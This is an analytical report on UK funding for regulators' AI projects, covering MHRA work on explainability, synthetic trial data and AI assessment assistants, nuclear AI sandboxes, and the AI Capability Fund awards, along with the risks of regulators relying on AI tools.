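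These two kinds of project help different people and carry different risks. When a regulator works out what the maker of an AI medical device has to prove, AI companies get clearer rules and patients get some protection from faulty devices. If the regulator instead uses AI to help assess applications, any company waiting for a decision may benefit, whether or not it sells AI, but the regulator has to make sure the software doesn't lead it into mistakes.

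| Type of project | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI products | 2 projects, £338,813 (3%) | None |
| Using AI | None | 7 projects, £4,260,078 (48%) |
| Synthetic data for clinical trials | 1 project, £750,387 (7%) | 1 project, £259,250 (3%) |

The first two rows include only projects whose official descriptions mention AI. The amounts cover whole projects, so they overstate the spending on AI itself. For example, the North Sea Transition Authority's grant pays for a better data viewer as well as a chatbot.

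Synthetic data has its own row because the official descriptions of those projects don't mention AI. When the UK government launched the fourth round, however, it listed "AI to boost clinical trials" among the third round's successes, apparently referring to the synthetic data project. Including synthetic data would raise the AI share to 10% of the third round and 51% of the fourth.

Timing explains much of the increase. Applications for the third round closed two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI was not among the priorities applicants had to address. By 2025 the government had an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called on regulators to build their AI capabilities.

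### The third round: AI in hospitals and nuclear sites

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) received £167,863 for an eight-month project on AI that helps clinicians make decisions. Some of these programs are "black boxes", which recommend a decision without showing their reasoning. Clinicians may then distrust a good recommendation or accept a bad one.

The project's entry in *Projects selected for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (2022)* distinguishes explainability from interpretability. A program is explainable if people can find out which factors it used and how much weight it gave each. It is interpretable if users can understand how its decision applies to their own situation. For example, if a program flags a lung scan as suspicious, the explanation might be that it gave most weight to a shadow in one corner. The doctor still has to judge whether the shadow matters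 for a patient with an old scar in the same place.

The MHRA thought the best solution might be models that are transparent from the start, but it also saw a possible role for more complex black-box models if someone could explain their recommendations. The project aimed to produce a method that regulators and clinicians could use for both kinds of model. This is difficult because an explanation produced afterwards can sound plausible without matching how the model reached its answer, so a regulator needs a way to check the explanation as well as the device.

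The Regulatory Innovation Office mentions this research in its annual report but gives no findings. The evaluators of the third round anonymised their examples, so their reports don't supply the findings either. The MHRA evidently didn't think the earlier project had settled the question, because it later returned to the subject in the AI Airlock, its separate sandbox for AI medical devices. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, a workshop of experts from the NHS, government, universities and industry recommended changes to the agency's policy and guidance on explainability.

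The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency received £170,950 for the other AI project, a pilot of the first sandbox run by UK nuclear regulators. They had little good practice to follow, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), so ONR asked an expert panel to choose two uses of AI to examine. Companies could discuss with the regulators how an idea might progress to real use, but the regulators kept these discussions separate from their formal decisions.

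The pilot led to further work, but there is little sign that it led to wider use of AI. When ONR applied for more money in 2025, it cited the pilot's recommendations as a starting point. It also acknowledged that nuclear sites still had few AI systems in active use, especially for safety-related functions.

### Artificial patients in clinical trials

The MHRA's largest third-round grant was for synthetic data, artificial records that resemble those of real patients. Recruiting enough people for trials of rare-disease treatments is often difficult, and random assignment can be hard to justify when it denies some patients a treatment that might extend their lives.

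The MHRA planned first to add artificial patients to small trials and see whether this made the results more useful. It would then create an entirely artificial control group to compare with patients who received the new treatment.

Both uses have statistical limits. A computer generates artificial patients from existing records, so they add no new observations of how people respond to a treatment. If researchers count them as real patients, the results will look more certain than they are. An artificial control group can also mislead if the patients in the original records were older or sicker than those in the trial, or were treated differently.

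The published results are modest. Puja Myles, who directs the MHRA's research data service, said the grant had helped the agency better understand when synthetic data could boost a trial's sample size. The MHRA's *Side effects from drug interactions to be predicted by AI* (2025) adds that earlier work suggests synthetic data can strengthen the evidence from trials in rare conditions and underrepresented groups. Neither gives a figure for how many real patients synthetic ones could replace.

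The second project, from the fourth round, covers trials in cancer, inflammatory bowel disease and rare childhood seizure conditions. It includes a sandbox to help turn the research into policy. The MHRA is working out when it should accept this kind of evidence, so the project is closer to regulating AI than to using it.

### The fourth round: AI tools for public bodies

At the launch of the fourth round, the UK government named "AI in healthcare", rather than AI in general, as one of its key growth areas. Only two of the seven AI projects are in healthcare, and they received £1.49 million. The other £2.77 million, almost two-thirds of the AI money, went to tools for film classification, flood risk, fire safety, heat networks and offshore data.

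The largest grant, £1 million, went to the MHRA's programme AI for Regulatory Insight, Safety and Efficiency (ARISE). The government's description mentions only the assessment of clinical trials, but the MHRA plans to pilot AI assistants in three areas of its work:

- **Scientific advice**, when a company asks how to develop a medicine or design its studies.
- **Clinical trial assessments**, when the agency decides whether a trial can go ahead.
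- **Licensing**, when it decides whether a company can sell the medicine.

The tools are meant to make the experts' work faster and more consistent. Greater consistency would help companies if assessors currently reach different conclusions about similar applications. However, assessors who rely on the same software could all make the same mistake.

The MHRA promises to keep "all final decisions in human hands". This covers only final decisions, so the software could still make smaller ones, such as which parts of an application to flag to an assessor. These choices can affect the outcome if the assessor never looks at what the software left out. The announcement does not explain how assessors will check the software's work.

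The British Board of Film Classification is developing a tool that generates metadata (structured information about a video's content) to support age ratings. The Regulatory Innovation Office expects it to speed up ratings and reduce businesses' compliance costs. Northumberland County Council's tool should help developers take flood risk into account before they apply for planning permission, when changing a design is cheaper.

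London Fire Brigade is developing an app that spots hazards through a smartphone camera and gives personalised safety advice in real time. If residents use the app themselves, they may act on its advice before any firefighter sees it. If the app then misses a hazard, its advice could be worse than none because it might falsely reassure them.

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services in England, is trying AI note-taking. The government's announcement says the tools should reduce the workload of health and social care workers, while the Regulatory Innovation Office says the commission will use them in inspections. Using the tools could give the commission first-hand experience of the products that the services it inspects are buying.

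The Environment Agency and the North Sea Transition Authority are mainly helping people find information. The agency's platform guides councils and businesses through the approval process for low-carbon heat networks. The authority's chatbot should make offshore energy data easier to find. Mistakes here are less dangerous than in medicine or fire safety, but a business that follows wrong advice could still lose time and money.

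### The AI Capability Fund

The Regulators' Pioneer Fund is open to any technology, whereas the RIO's separate AI Capability Fund for regulators requires every project to involve AI. The AI Capability Fund also had a tighter timetable. ONR submitted its bid on 30 June 2025 and planned to finish its project by the end of March 2026, while projects in the Pioneer Fund's fourth round had until September.

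The fund supports projects that develop the regulation of AI in the UK and projects that use AI to improve regulation. ONR's bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), quotes both aims as objectives of the fund, along with a third, to support the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

| Recipient | Purpose | Type |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA | Predicting harmful interactions between medicines | Mainly using AI |
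| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | An online library of digital regulation | Using AI |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Analysing accident reports; assistants and simulators for drone approvals | Using AI |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Speeding up funding for infrastructure | Using AI |
| ONR | A sandbox for AI in nuclear installations | Regulating AI |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Preparing for real-world tests of AI data protection technologies | Regulating AI |
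| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Research on rules for off-road autonomous vehicles | Regulating AI |

The government announced the awards in stages. In September 2025, it promised £2.7 million (*Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*), which would go to five regulators, according to City AM (*Peter Kyle pushes AI regulation changes to support UK businesses*). By October the total was £3.6 million. The MHRA's £859,650, announced that month, would account for almost all of the increase.

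That grant pays for a drug-interaction study with the University of Dundee and the company PhaSER Biomedical. About 8.4 million people in England regularly take five or more prescribed medicines. The researchers will use AI to look for signs of harmful combinations in anonymised NHS records, focusing on heart and circulation medicines. They will then test these signs in laboratory models that mimic how the human body processes drugs.

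The laboratory work is essential because people who take many medicines are often sicker to begin with, so the records alone may not show whether a combination of medicines or the patients' illnesses caused the harm. The MHRA wants to produce a tool for doctors, along with guidance for companies on using AI and patient records as evidence. The guidance is the part of the project that concerns regulating AI.

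The online library from the DRCF (2025), the forum of digital regulators, may do more than publish existing rules. In February 2026 the head of the RIO told MPs that AI could remove identifying details from regulators' confidential advice to individual companies and turn it into general guidance (Hersey, 2026, *AI could rework regulators' confidential advice for wider use, UK lawmakers told*). This could extend the benefits of a sandbox to companies that never took part. However, advice that suits one product may be wrong for another, so someone would have to check that the general version is still correct.

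### The nuclear sandbox and other results from 2026

ONR received £261,028 for its second AI sandbox, again working with the Environment Agency. ONR (2025) proposed two test cases for AI. One was reading radiographs, which are X-ray images that show whether a weld has flaws. The other was sorting nuclear waste, including separating intermediate-level waste from the less radioactive low-level waste.

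In the sandbox proposed in the bid, experts would first hold a workshop on how to show that an AI system is reliable enough for its job. The regulators and companies would then draft outlines of mock safety cases. A safety case is an operator's argument that an activity is safe, and a mock one lets both sides find weak points in the argument before a real application depends on it.

ONR also wanted to deal with a barrier that has little to do with safety. Nuclear companies had told it that they avoided new technology partly because they could not predict how regulators would respond, which made projects risky to plan. ONR proposed a scale of "regulatory readiness" to show how close an AI system was to being acceptable for a particular use. The possible criteria were:

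- how well people understand the ways the system can fail, and the consequences
- whether independent safeguards would catch a failure
- whether there is experience from other industries or from trials without radioactive material
- whether the roles of the AI and the human operators are clear.

These criteria could be useful outside the nuclear industry, since they concern how a system fails and what happens next. Companies might mistake a high score for a promise of approval. ONR intended to reduce uncertainty without weakening its independent assessment of each safety case.

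ONR completed the project in seven months and published its report in May (ONR, 2026). The bid cited an estimate that better waste characterisation alone could save several hundred million pounds. Those savings depend on operators using the technology, which a sandbox can encourage but not ensure.

In July 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office published reports on a sandbox that would temporarily exempt companies from some data protection rules while they tested AI. Its AI Capability Fund grant may have paid for the reports. The office expected significant benefits but limited demand, with about 36 organisations taking part by 2040 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*). The sandbox would need an Act of Parliament and safeguards for people's rights, so a grant could pay for its design but would not be enough to open it.

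The RIO also planned a hackathon with IBM for spring 2026, when the AI Capability Fund projects were finishing. Regulators and experts were to design AI tools together, such as one that gives businesses immediate feedback on their applications. Neither the RIO nor IBM appears to have published an account of the event.

### Can regulators rely on their own AI?

In June 2026 the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum listed bias, data security and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) among the risks of using generative AI in supervision and enforcement. MLex's *UK digital regulators accelerate adoption of AI tools for enforcement, supervision* (2026) reports that the regulators are testing shared rules for governing the tools, ways of writing instructions for them and methods of evaluating their output.

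Ministers have also tried to reassure people who fear that faster approvals will mean weaker checks. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said "This isn't about cutting safety corners" when he announced the AI Capability Fund awards. The MHRA has offered a more specific safeguard, promising that people will make the final decisions.

How much that promise protects patients depends on how assessors use the software. They may save little time if they recheck everything it produces, but they will miss some of its errors if they check only a sample. The MHRA's work on medical devices describes a similar problem for clinicians, who may put too much trust in a tool they do not understand. The agency could test whether its assessors do the same by giving similar applications to experts with and without the software. It would need to compare the problems they miss as well as the time they take.

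### Sector projects and general-purpose AI

The AI projects in both funds deal with particular sectors or uses, such as medical devices, nuclear sites and planning applications. None of their published descriptions mentions testing general-purpose AI models for dangerous capabilities or for attempts to escape human control. The chatbots and assistants may well run on such models. If they do, the regulators will depend partly on safety tests by the companies that supply the models.

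One reason for the gap is that most bodies eligible for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund regulate a single sector or a local area. The MHRA, for instance, can decide whether an AI device is safe for patients, but that does not give it authority over the underlying model when people use it for other purposes.

The digital library should help companies find the rules that apply to general-purpose AI, but it will not show whether a model is safe.

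The government has put more money into testing AI through other programmes. The Department of Health and Social Care has allocated the AI Airlock £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*. That matches the maximum value of the whole AI Capability Fund. In September 2025 the government also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for tools that help independent experts check whether AI systems are trustworthy.
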